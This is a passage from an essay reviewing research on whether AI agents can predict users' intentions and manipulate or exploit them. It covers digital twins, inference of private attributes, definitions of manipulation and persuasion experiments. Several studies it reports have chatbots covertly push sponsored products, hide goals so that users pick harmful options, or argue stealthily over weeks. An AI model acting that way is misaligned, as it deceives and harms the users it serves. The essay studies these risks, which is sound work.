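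Both studies concern the very near future. When the volunteers saw the box asking what they wanted to do, they had already switched apps and were seconds from acting on the intention. The worry about steering mostly concerns intentions that form earlier, while there is still time to change them. An agent that can read a calendar and email might learn on Monday about a plan for Friday, but neither study measured how often a system can do that.

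### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given one person's data and asked to answer or choose as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. The twins had to predict answers that the researchers had withheld.

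The first version of the study became known for its finding that twins based on the interviews matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The revised version uses a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for the main twins and includes more comparisons.

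| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age and race | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives about 92%, so the newer twins look even better on the measure that made the study famous. But giving everyone the most common answer scores about 75% on the same measure, without using any information about the individual. A fairer summary is that the twins closed about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency, which is a real achievement but less dramatic than a score of 92%.

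Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the twins and the real people new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins' accuracy was 0.748. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

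Random answers do so well because this measure gives partial credit. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Peng and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. The average was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people.

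### Why a twin can be accurate and still know little

A twin's predictions can be highly accurate and still correlate weakly with people's actual answers. If 75% of people answer yes to a question, a twin that always answers yes will be right 75% of the time. But because it gives the same answer for everyone, it can't be used to tell which people would say no.

Personal data can also improve the correlation without improving accuracy. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographic profiles who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A twin with their full data might predict 3 and 5. Both methods are wrong by one point each time, but only the second correctly predicts which person feels less in control. Similarly, on a real question about lack of control, full data raised the correlation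 from about 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

The arithmetic explains only part of the disagreement. Personal data added about 12 percentage points to accuracy in the study by Park and colleagues and almost nothing in the study by Peng and colleagues. The most likely reason is that the studies asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues used the General Social Survey, which asks about religion, politics and family, all subjects that people talk about when they describe their lives. They removed questions that the interview repeated, but the interviews still gave the answer to about one question in ten and useful clues to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about unfamiliar situations, and a personality test taken months earlier may have little bearing on whether someone will share a given article.

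Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, considered the same explanation. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with twins from the dataset that Peng and colleagues had used. The twins could reproduce an experiment's average effect but gave little information about which people differed from the average. The researchers then added a study of political attitudes, where a person's party should be a strong clue. Newer models and richer data improved some results, but not reliably enough to let researchers question fewer people.

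A twin can therefore be much more useful for influencing a population than for influencing one member of it. A company choosing a single advertisement for a million customers needs their average response, while a personal agent choosing when to approach one user needs information about how that user differs from the rest.

In 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's did. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. The twins also tended to correctly answer factual questions that people got wrong, because language models have trouble imitating ignorance. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

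Park and colleagues' newer twins did better on some of these points. Twins with both interview and survey data gave the same answer as the real person 73% of the time and the same answer as a model with no personal information 64% of the time, so they had captured something specific to that person. Accuracy varied by income and education no more than those groups varied in how consistently they answered the same question twice.

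But the newer twins did poorly at predicting choices with money at stake, the test that matters most for the worry about steering. Participants played five games in which they could share money, trust a stranger or contribute to a common fund. The twins' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 when using demographic facts alone and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. The interviews and surveys had improved the twins' predictions of people's stated attitudes, but not of their choices in these games.

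### What conversations reveal

A conversation can reveal more than the person means to disclose. Park and colleagues distinguish answers that a model finds in the interview from answers that it infers. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. Much of this information was in what people said rather than how they said it. When the researchers replaced the interviews with lists of bullet points, the twins' accuracy on attitudes fell by less than one percentage point, to 68.7%.

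When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each two-hour interview, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A few long conversations on similar subjects may therefore be enough for an assistant to learn most of what it can learn about someone's opinions in this way.

Personality was harder to infer precisely. Predicting average traits for everyone gave an error of 0.65 points on a five-point scale. Twins based on the interviews reduced the error to 0.57, and adding survey answers reduced it to 0.47. People who took the same test twice differed from their own earlier results by 0.30 points.

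People don't usually tell a chatbot their life story, and ordinary conversations appear to reveal less about their personalities. Heinrich Peters, Moran Cerf and Sandra Matz (2024) had people chat with a bot based on GPT-4, then compared its estimates of their personalities with their answers to a questionnaire. The average correlation was about 0.44 when the bot was told to draw out relevant information, but about 0.22 when the conversation was more natural. A company could therefore learn considerably more about users by having its assistant ask the right questions, which users might mistake for friendly interest.

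Facts can be easier to infer than traits. Robin Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models Reddit comments and asked for details such as the writer's location, age, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, which is known for this unusual way of turning at a junction. The 85% figure doesn't apply to every chatbot user, because the comments were public and the researchers chose details for which human readers could find evidence. But someone who discusses their job, health and family with an assistant for months probably supplies many more clues.

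### Reading decisions from the brain

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Chun Siong Soon and colleagues, 2008) provides the best-known evidence that a machine can detect a decision before the person is aware of it. Volunteers lay in a scanner that measures blood flow in the brain and pressed a button with their left or right hand whenever they felt like it. They then reported when they had decided. Patterns of activity near the front of the brain predicted which hand they would use up to seven seconds before the time they gave for their decision, or perhaps ten, because blood flow responds slowly to brain activity.

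The predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska (2012) later showed that a person's previous button presses can predict the next one about as well, because people are bad at behaving randomly. The early brain activity may therefore reflect a slight leaning or a habit. The choice also had no consequences, so it was more like tapping a finger than planning a weekend.

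Decoders have improved greatly since then, but mainly at recovering words. For *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), Jarod Lévy and colleagues at Meta recorded volunteers' brain activity as they typed sentences they had just memorised. Their decoder got about a third of the characters wrong on average when it used a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields, and about two-thirds wrong when it used scalp electrodes, which are much cheaper and easier to wear. The magnetic scanner needs a shielded room and a person who keeps still.

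Brain implants do better. Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) worked with four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Their system decoded sentences that the participants imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. It could also pick up some unprompted inner speech, such as counting, so the researchers tested a password that users had to think of before decoding began. The participants had undergone brain surgery and helped train the system. None of these decoders can secretly read a passerby's plans, and for now phone data reveals far more about most people's intentions.

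### Where the remaining errors come from

Some errors occur because people are inconsistent. In Park and colleagues' study, participants gave a different answer to about one survey question in five when they returned after two weeks. A system could in principle predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them, although their consistency is sometimes treated as a ceiling on prediction. If someone answers yes nine times out of ten, more or less at random, two of their answers will agree 82% of the time, but a system that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. Some apparent inconsistency may also be a change of mind, which a system with more recent information could detect.

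Missing data explains another large share of the errors. Interview and survey answers together raised accuracy from about 60% to 73%. The phone studies used only what appeared on screen, and a screenshot can't show that the user has a headache or has just promised to call a friend. This limit is probably easing quickly, since personal agents now connect to email, photos and calendars. But the results with shortened interviews suggest that more data of the same kind adds progressively less accuracy. None of these studies measured how much a year of connected email would add.

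Some of the models' limits are shrinking much faster than others. In the tests of planting false beliefs, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, succeeded in one task out of 440. GPT-5, released less than a year and a half later, succeeded in 350. Part of the difference is that Haiku was a cheap model even when it was new, but larger models have also improved a great deal at such problems.

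Greater general ability has helped digital twins much less. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in place of the older GPT-4.1, and neither did better overall. In Park and colleagues' study, a fairly small model trained on other participants' answers beat Claude Opus 5.5, which had no such training. Records of how many people behave may therefore be more useful for this purpose than a more capable model. Companies with millions of users have such records, which academic researchers usually lack.

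In the money games, people's own choices differed by an average of 0.21 between the two sessions, so their inconsistency may account for much of the twins' error of 0.29. But the twins' choices were also too close to those that would earn the most money, and neither interviews nor surveys reduced this bias. The specially trained model had a smaller error, but it achieved this by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone, and it overestimated people's generosity. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect their behaviour when they have something to gain.

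Better prediction also wouldn't establish what a person wants, since behaviour alone isn't enough evidence of that. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a user who habitually procrastinates. A model that predicts this user perfectly will predict more procrastination, and an assistant that acts on those predictions will help them put things off.

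## The difference between serving an intention and exploiting it

Knowing that someone wants to see a film is useful to a friend who would like to go along, and also to a cinema with empty seats. A personal agent that learns of the wish could act for either of them. Anyone who claims that such knowledge can be used against that person therefore has to say when help becomes exploitation. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several tests for this, mostly while trying to define manipulation.

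### What counts as manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) compares manipulation with two more familiar kinds of influence, persuasion and coercion. The manager of a car dealership wants her sales team to work late in summer. She can argue that customers shop later on long evenings, so the team would earn more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because she openly gives the team reasons they can inspect and reject. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she is coercing them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option. They would still know why they stayed, whereas manipulated people don't fully know why they acted as they did.

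Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as an anxiety or a lack of information, and they succeed more often when they target one particular person's weaknesses. But the definition requires only that the influence be hidden. Susser and colleagues give the example of someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of the drinker are tempting the drinker, not manipulating, because the drinker can see what they are doing. Other friends hear about a planned evening of martinis and quietly post articles on alcohol and weight gain where the drinker will see them. These friends have manipulated the drinker, even though the drinker stays sober and agrees that this was the better choice.

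The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that it is hard to define when an influence is hidden. Gruesome pictures on cigarette packets, for example, come with no explanation of the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden only if that guess were badly wrong, for example if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to use the pictures to drive smokers to drink. By this standard, people can use an agent safely without knowing how a language model works, but not if they are wrong about whose interests it serves.

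*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) is more concerned with how software adapts to people. A nudge is a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding anything or significantly changing the costs, such as putting the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. A hypernudge is a nudge that software continually adjusts to one person. A speed hump treats every driver alike, even an ambulance driver, whereas Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, calculates another from the car's new position. The company also collects data that it can reuse elsewhere, and trends among all its users affect what each driver sees next. Yeung distinguishes the objection that the people behind a nudge may have bad motives from the objection that even a well-meant nudge can bypass people's reasoning.

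Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, asked how an AI system might manipulate people when its designers never meant it to. They discuss four marks of manipulation:

- **Incentive:** changing the person would increase the reward the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about whether it has a mind.
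- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** on one definition, the person would have been better off without the system's action.

Carroll and colleagues find problems with all four and don't combine them into a final definition. For instance, a system may have an incentive it never acts on because it had too little training to discover what works.

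### One film, six ways to suggest it

In this example, an agent correctly infers that its tired user would like to see a film. None of the three accounts discusses the case, so the verdicts in the table come from applying their definitions to it.

| What the agent does | Susser and colleagues | Yeung | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books a seat when the user asks | No manipulation | No hypernudge | No attempt to change the user |
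| Suggests the film unasked | Persuasion | Hypernudge if it keeps adapting to the user, but perhaps harmless | Persuasion, if the user understands and assents |
| Suggests it because the cinema secretly paid | Manipulation | Hypernudge with a suspect motive | Covert; the other marks depend on the details |
| Waits until the user is too tired to compare options | Manipulation, if the user doesn't know about the timing | Hypernudge that gets around reasoning | Covert and probably intended; harm uncertain |
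| Leaves out a free screening nearby | Manipulation | Hypernudge that distorts an informed choice | Coercive power, if the user relies on the agent |
| First makes the user feel overworked | Manipulation | Hypernudge that works on emotions | Probably all four marks, if training rewarded bookings |

The payment can make the suggestion exploitative even if the film, the message and the evening stay the same. The user assumes that the agent suggested the film because they would enjoy it, and this is no longer true. The case is less clear under the criteria proposed by Carroll and colleagues. The payment gives the company a motive, but the system has an incentive in their sense only if bookings at that cinema increased its reward in training. If the company instead tells an already trained model to favour the cinema, inspecting the training would not reveal this. There may also be no harm, since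 the user may love the film.

Susser and colleagues would still object, even if the user would have gone to the same film anyway. They hold that manipulation interferes with how a person decides, whatever the outcome. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better. Other philosophers hold that manipulation must change what the person does, so a booking does not prove manipulation, since the user may already have planned to go.

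The accounts disagree about an agent that waits until the user is tired and admits to it. Suppose the user knows that suggestions arrive at ten at night because tired people say yes. On Susser and colleagues' account, this is temptation, as it is for the drinker surrounded by martinis. But the complaint that a nudge gets around people's reasoning still applies, because knowing about the timing doesn't make the user less tired.

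Carroll and colleagues say that a search engine exercises coercive power when people depend on it and it hides results for its own ends. The free screening seems to be a case of this, but "manipulation" is the better word, because under their own distinction coerced people are aware of the influence and don't assent to it. A user who never hears of the free screening isn't aware of any influence.

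When the agent first makes the user feel overworked, perhaps by bringing up unread emails at dinner, it helps create the wish it then satisfies. This is the clearest case for Carroll and colleagues. Their test, borrowed from research on incentives, is whether a system can increase its reward through some feature of the world, here the user's mood.

### Open pressure

An agent could also ask about the film five times in one evening and add that the user's friends will be disappointed. Most people would call this manipulative, even though the agent has hidden nothing. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as the main difficulty for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues answer that someone who gives in to a guilt trip they recognise either couldn't resist it, which makes it coercion,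 or could have resisted it and acted on a bad reason.

Their answer is consistent, but it classes a successful guilt trip as either a threat or a weak argument, and a guilt trip seems different from both. The philosopher Robert Noggle suggests that tricks and pressure both work by causing mistakes. A trick gives people a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. Critics doubt that pressure always works this way. A broader definition, which covers both tricks and pressure, describes manipulation as influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, often without their noticing. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly accepts covertness as a good indication of manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. The broader definition suits personal agents better, because someone could notice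 an agent's persistence every day and still give in to it.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

Perhaps nobody at the company decided to take advantage of tired users. The software sent suggestions at different hours, kept whatever led to bookings and ended up sending them at ten at night. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden, so the software doesn't seem to be manipulating anyone. The company may still be at fault on their account, because they also criticise any strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

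Carroll and colleagues judge the behaviour by whether it is systematic. If the user starts going to bed an hour earlier and the suggestions also move an hour earlier, the timing looks planned. One late message sent at random would not count. This kind of test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does require someone who can change the circumstances and watch what happens.

Some philosophers would define manipulation without requiring intention. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* argues for a concept of manipulation under which the algorithm itself is the manipulator. *Rethinking Manipulation*, also from Cardiff University, explains how influence can be unintended without being an accident. The software sends the late message at ten because messages at that hour sell tickets, so the message has a function. Another option, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia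 of Philosophy, is to trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

Blaming the designers is more useful in practice, because an algorithm can't be fined. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible for systems whose behaviour they can't fully predict. The user loses the same amount whichever account is right, so the claim that knowledge of people's intentions can be used against them doesn't depend on whether machines have intentions of their own.

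### A ticket for 17

A seller can also profit from someone's intention without changing their mind. Suppose a cinema normally charges 12 for a ticket, and one customer would pay up to 18 to see tonight's film. Buying at 12 would leave them 6 better off. If the cinema infers their limit and charges them 17, they still buy but are only 1 better off, and the cinema gains the other 5. The customer wanted to see the film all along, and nobody lied to them. They would lose the 5 even if the cinema announced that it sets a personal price for each customer.

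Exploiting an intention means using knowledge of what someone wants or plans to benefit another party at that person's expense. The ticket seems to be an example, but the customer is better off than if they had stayed at home. *Exploitation* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone and allows that both sides may gain. The victim is worse off only compared with a fair deal, so whether the customer has lost 5 depends on whether 12 was a fair price.

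An equal split of the gains is a poor test of whether a deal is fair. If the seat would otherwise stay empty and filling it costs nothing, the sale creates a gain of 18 at any price the customer will accept. An equal split would make the fair price 9, so the cinema would be exploiting this customer even at 12. The test gives absurd results in more serious cases. In the encyclopedia's example, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets about 99.9% of the gain, so the test would treat the water seller as the victim.

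John Locke's answer, from 1661, fits the ticket example better. He thought the just price was the going rate in the place where the sale happens. A merchant may charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because everyone there pays more. But if anchors usually sell for 100 pounds, it is unjust to charge a captain 5,000 because his ship is in distress. By this standard, charging one person 17 for the ticket is unjust when everyone else pays 12. In Alan Wertheimer's modern version, the fair price is the one a competitive market would set if neither side were under undue pressure or knew more than the other.

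Critics reply that pressure doesn't always make a price unfair. Someone who forgot their lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and the seller has done nothing wrong. A keen filmgoer is more like that hungry customer than like the captain. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, holds that exploiting people means taking advantage of a vulnerability and is not wrong by definition. Keenness is hardly a vulnerability, but a settled plan can create one. By Friday evening, someone who has hired a babysitter and promised to meet friends at the cinema has few alternatives. A seller who knows about the plan can charge them extra for their lack of alternatives as well as for their love of films.

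Personal prices can also help people. Someone who would pay at most 10 stays at home when tickets cost 12. A cinema that infers this limit could offer them a seat for 9, and both would gain. The case for calling the 17 ticket exploitative is strongest if the cinema learned the customer's limit from the customer's own agent. A human negotiator who told the other side how much a client was willing to pay would betray the client, even if the client was happy with the purchase.

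Manipulation can likewise occur without exploitation. The friends who posted articles about alcohol manipulated the drinker but gained nothing at the drinker's expense.

### If everything influences people

A sceptic can object that if influence is the problem, all advice and design are suspect, because some influence is unavoidable. An agent has to mention one film first and send its message at some hour. A doctor has to say either that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and the choice affects how many agree to it. Carroll and colleagues partly agree. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed, would include a program that puts maths exercises in the order that helps pupils learn, even though the program has to influence pupils to be useful.

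The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on manipulation responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a passenger on his way to a job interview to shove a rival for the job out of the door. Influence can be unavoidable in general and still be wrong in a particular case. The example is less helpful for judging an agent, which may calculate every suggestion it makes and so have no accidental influence to compare with the deliberate kind. Judging an agent requires another test, one that distinguishes wrongful deliberate influence, such as the shove, from acceptable deliberate influence, such as the maths lesson.

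Disclosure is the most popular candidate. In Yeung's example, a cafeteria puts up a sign explaining that it displays healthy food prominently so that customers will choose it. The sign removes the deception, especially if customers can eat elsewhere, though it may also weaken the nudge. But much depends on what a notice reveals. Yeung imagines Facebook announcing that its algorithm serves the company's commercial success, and argues that this could not authorise the company to favour certain politicians secretly. A notice that admitted the favouritism might authorise it, if people read the notice. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one encounters would take 244 hours a year.

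*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies a more practical form of disclosure, an interface that exposes manipulation to users while they are talking to an AI system. This could help the user whose agent has a secret sponsor. It would do less for someone too tired to act on a warning, and it would not help the customer who pays 17 if every cinema in town does the same.

Another test is whose interest the influence serves. By this test, the 17 ticket is wrong and the maths lesson is acceptable, but so is the friends' secret campaign against martinis, which many people would resent if they found out. Interests often overlap too, so a cinema may pay an agent to recommend a film that is the best choice for the user anyway. Judging whether the user benefited requires knowing what they wanted, which behaviour alone can't establish, and what would have happened without the influence. Carroll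 and colleagues point out that people's preferences also change when nobody is manipulating them.

The third possibility is to ask whether people would endorse the influence if they knew about it. This test fits the examples best. Most users would be content to learn that an agent had suggested a film because they had mentioned it, but annoyed to learn that it had waited until they were exhausted to do so. The customer who paid 17 would presumably object too, although nobody had manipulated them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that companies could ask users how they want to be influenced, for instance how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and after making a change, ask whether they approve of it. They also note that companies have a conflict of interest when users want to spend less time.

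But the influence may have affected the person asked to judge it. A user whose agent made them feel overworked may sincerely say they are grateful for the evening out. Asking in advance avoids this problem for a single evening, since the user can say on Monday whether the agent may bring up work to sell a ticket. Asking in advance helps much less when an agent has been influencing someone for years, because even their answer on Monday may partly reflect that influence.

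## How far AI can change what people choose

An agent that knows someone's plans can exploit them only if it can also affect what that person does. Many experiments measure how much a conversation with an AI system changes people's opinions or choices, and a few also measure how much more persuasive the system is when it has information about the person. A chatbot with a goal can sway many people within minutes, but personal information has so far added little to the effect, at least in arguments about politics.

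### Against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text chats with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group who chatted to an AI about something neutral. The AI models moved opinions by an average of about 13 points. Ordinary people recruited online moved them by 4.7 points, the best performers from a tournament of more than 1,100 such people by 7.2, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3.

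The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They then reached 9.7 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

The models' advantage came mainly from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, they tied with the coached debaters. These limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were false.

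In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

Most of the models' effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. After four and a half months, neither the models nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations.

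### A chatbot with something to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied purchases instead of opinions. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

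| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

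People who noticed no bias count as zero in the accuracy figures. Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but the sponsored books' share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. The warning and labels reduced that share by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance. All five models in the experiment had similar effects.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books and added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. Talking down the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praise did. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups.

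Few participants seem to have cared much about their book. The average price in the catalogue was $7.40, yet about two-thirds of people accepted the researchers' offer to trade their book for one dollar. People whom the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers explained the trick, the share who kept their books fell by about five percentage points. A person choosing a car or a mortgage would presumably be harder to steer.

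### Hidden goals and riskier choices

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional problems. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an excessive purchase or blaming oneself for a conflict. People rated the options, talked to an assistant and rated them again. One assistant tried to help, while another secretly promoted a harmful option.

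In the emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option 42% of the time with the manipulative assistant and 13% with the helpful one. In the financial problems, the figures were 61% and 28%, although the paper's abstract gives 36% for the helpful assistant. These gaps are larger than the harm caused by manipulation, because the helpful assistant also protected people from mistakes they might have made alone. At least three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant still called it helpful. A manipulative assistant that also had a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency, was no more effective than one with only a hidden goal.

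*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Google DeepMind, similarly found that an AI told to use manipulative tactics usually changed people's beliefs and actions about as often as one told not to deceive anyone. The researchers had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India learn about a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. Some read cards with one-sided arguments, and the rest talked to a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal. In the policy conversations, 30% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained manipulative tactics, compared with 9% from the other version. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change.

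Gemini outperformed the cards most clearly in finance, the only subject in which it also made people more willing to commit their own bonus money. In health it had little advantage, and on one measure the version told not to deceive did worse than the cards. Gemini may have been more cautious about health, or people may have trusted the health cards more because they looked like customer reviews. People in India also responded differently from those in the other two countries, so a result from one subject or country may not hold in another.

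Both studies suggest that an assistant's hidden goal matters more than its tactics. A filter that blocks guilt trips and false urgency would therefore miss much of the problem.

### What knowing the person adds

None of these results required the AI to know much about people in advance. Early evidence on whether such knowledge helps was mixed. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no advantage when GPT-4 tailored political messages to personal facts. They suggested that the best case for a policy may be the same for everyone, or that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe. In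 their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed that their result did not rule out an advantage from tailoring with better models or methods.

A debate experiment then appeared to show that personal information makes AI much more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without it. GPT-4 without the information was about as persuasive as a human.

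The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. Their best estimate is that the facts raised the odds by 49%, with a range of uncertainty from slightly below zero to 128%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 with personal facts can beat an ordinary person, but weak evidence that the facts were the reason.

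In the largest test, using personal information made AI models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Some models received the person's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation of it. The researchers trained others on conversations that came with nine further facts, such as age and party, or used a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personal information moved people's views by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. Models told simply to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points, and telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.3.

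The two studies conflict less than they seem. The debate experiment had only 150 debates for each type of opponent, too few to measure a small effect. It also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the argument that suited the listener may have mattered more. A model that can write hundreds of words can include several arguments and let the listener respond to whichever they like. Poor data is less likely to explain the small benefit in the larger study, because a person's own account of why they hold a view should be useful to anyone trying to change it.

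But these experiments tested only whether personal information improves an argument. An agent that knows a person's plans can also use them to choose what to offer and when, and none of the experiments varied what the AI knew about people's plans. The book experiment comes closest, because shoppers told the chatbots what they wanted to read. The chatbots tailored their descriptions to the shopper much more often for sponsored books, and Salvi and colleagues found that this tailoring was associated with more people choosing those books.

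### Assistants that remember

A personal agent may draw on months of conversations instead of six facts. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested a short version of this at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. The chatbot was given summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no background information for a third.

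Each day, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful, but memory made no detectable difference to either. Afterwards, the chatbot suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and all three groups accepted about the same number of the impossible ones. The group whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, and the amount they revealed about themselves grew faster. Both differences were small and came from exploratory analyses, in which some apparent effects are likely to be chance. On the first day, people whose chatbots were instructed to personalise were less willing to take advice, perhaps because the familiarity felt intrusive.

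The study suggests that five days of memory doesn't make people much more compliant, but this chatbot wasn't designed to sell anything or change anyone's mind, so the study can't show what a persuader could do with the same memory. Researchers are already designing such persuaders. *MERIT* (2026) describes an agent for conversations with the same user over several years. It keeps separate records of past sessions, the user's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies have worked, and how the user negotiates. A salesperson with a good memory can keep track of much the same things, but not for millions of customers.

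### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and had people discuss a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. People who already used another AI could bring a summary of their preferences from it. After four weeks, the chatbot began secretly arguing with some participants about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued against each person's initial view, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation.

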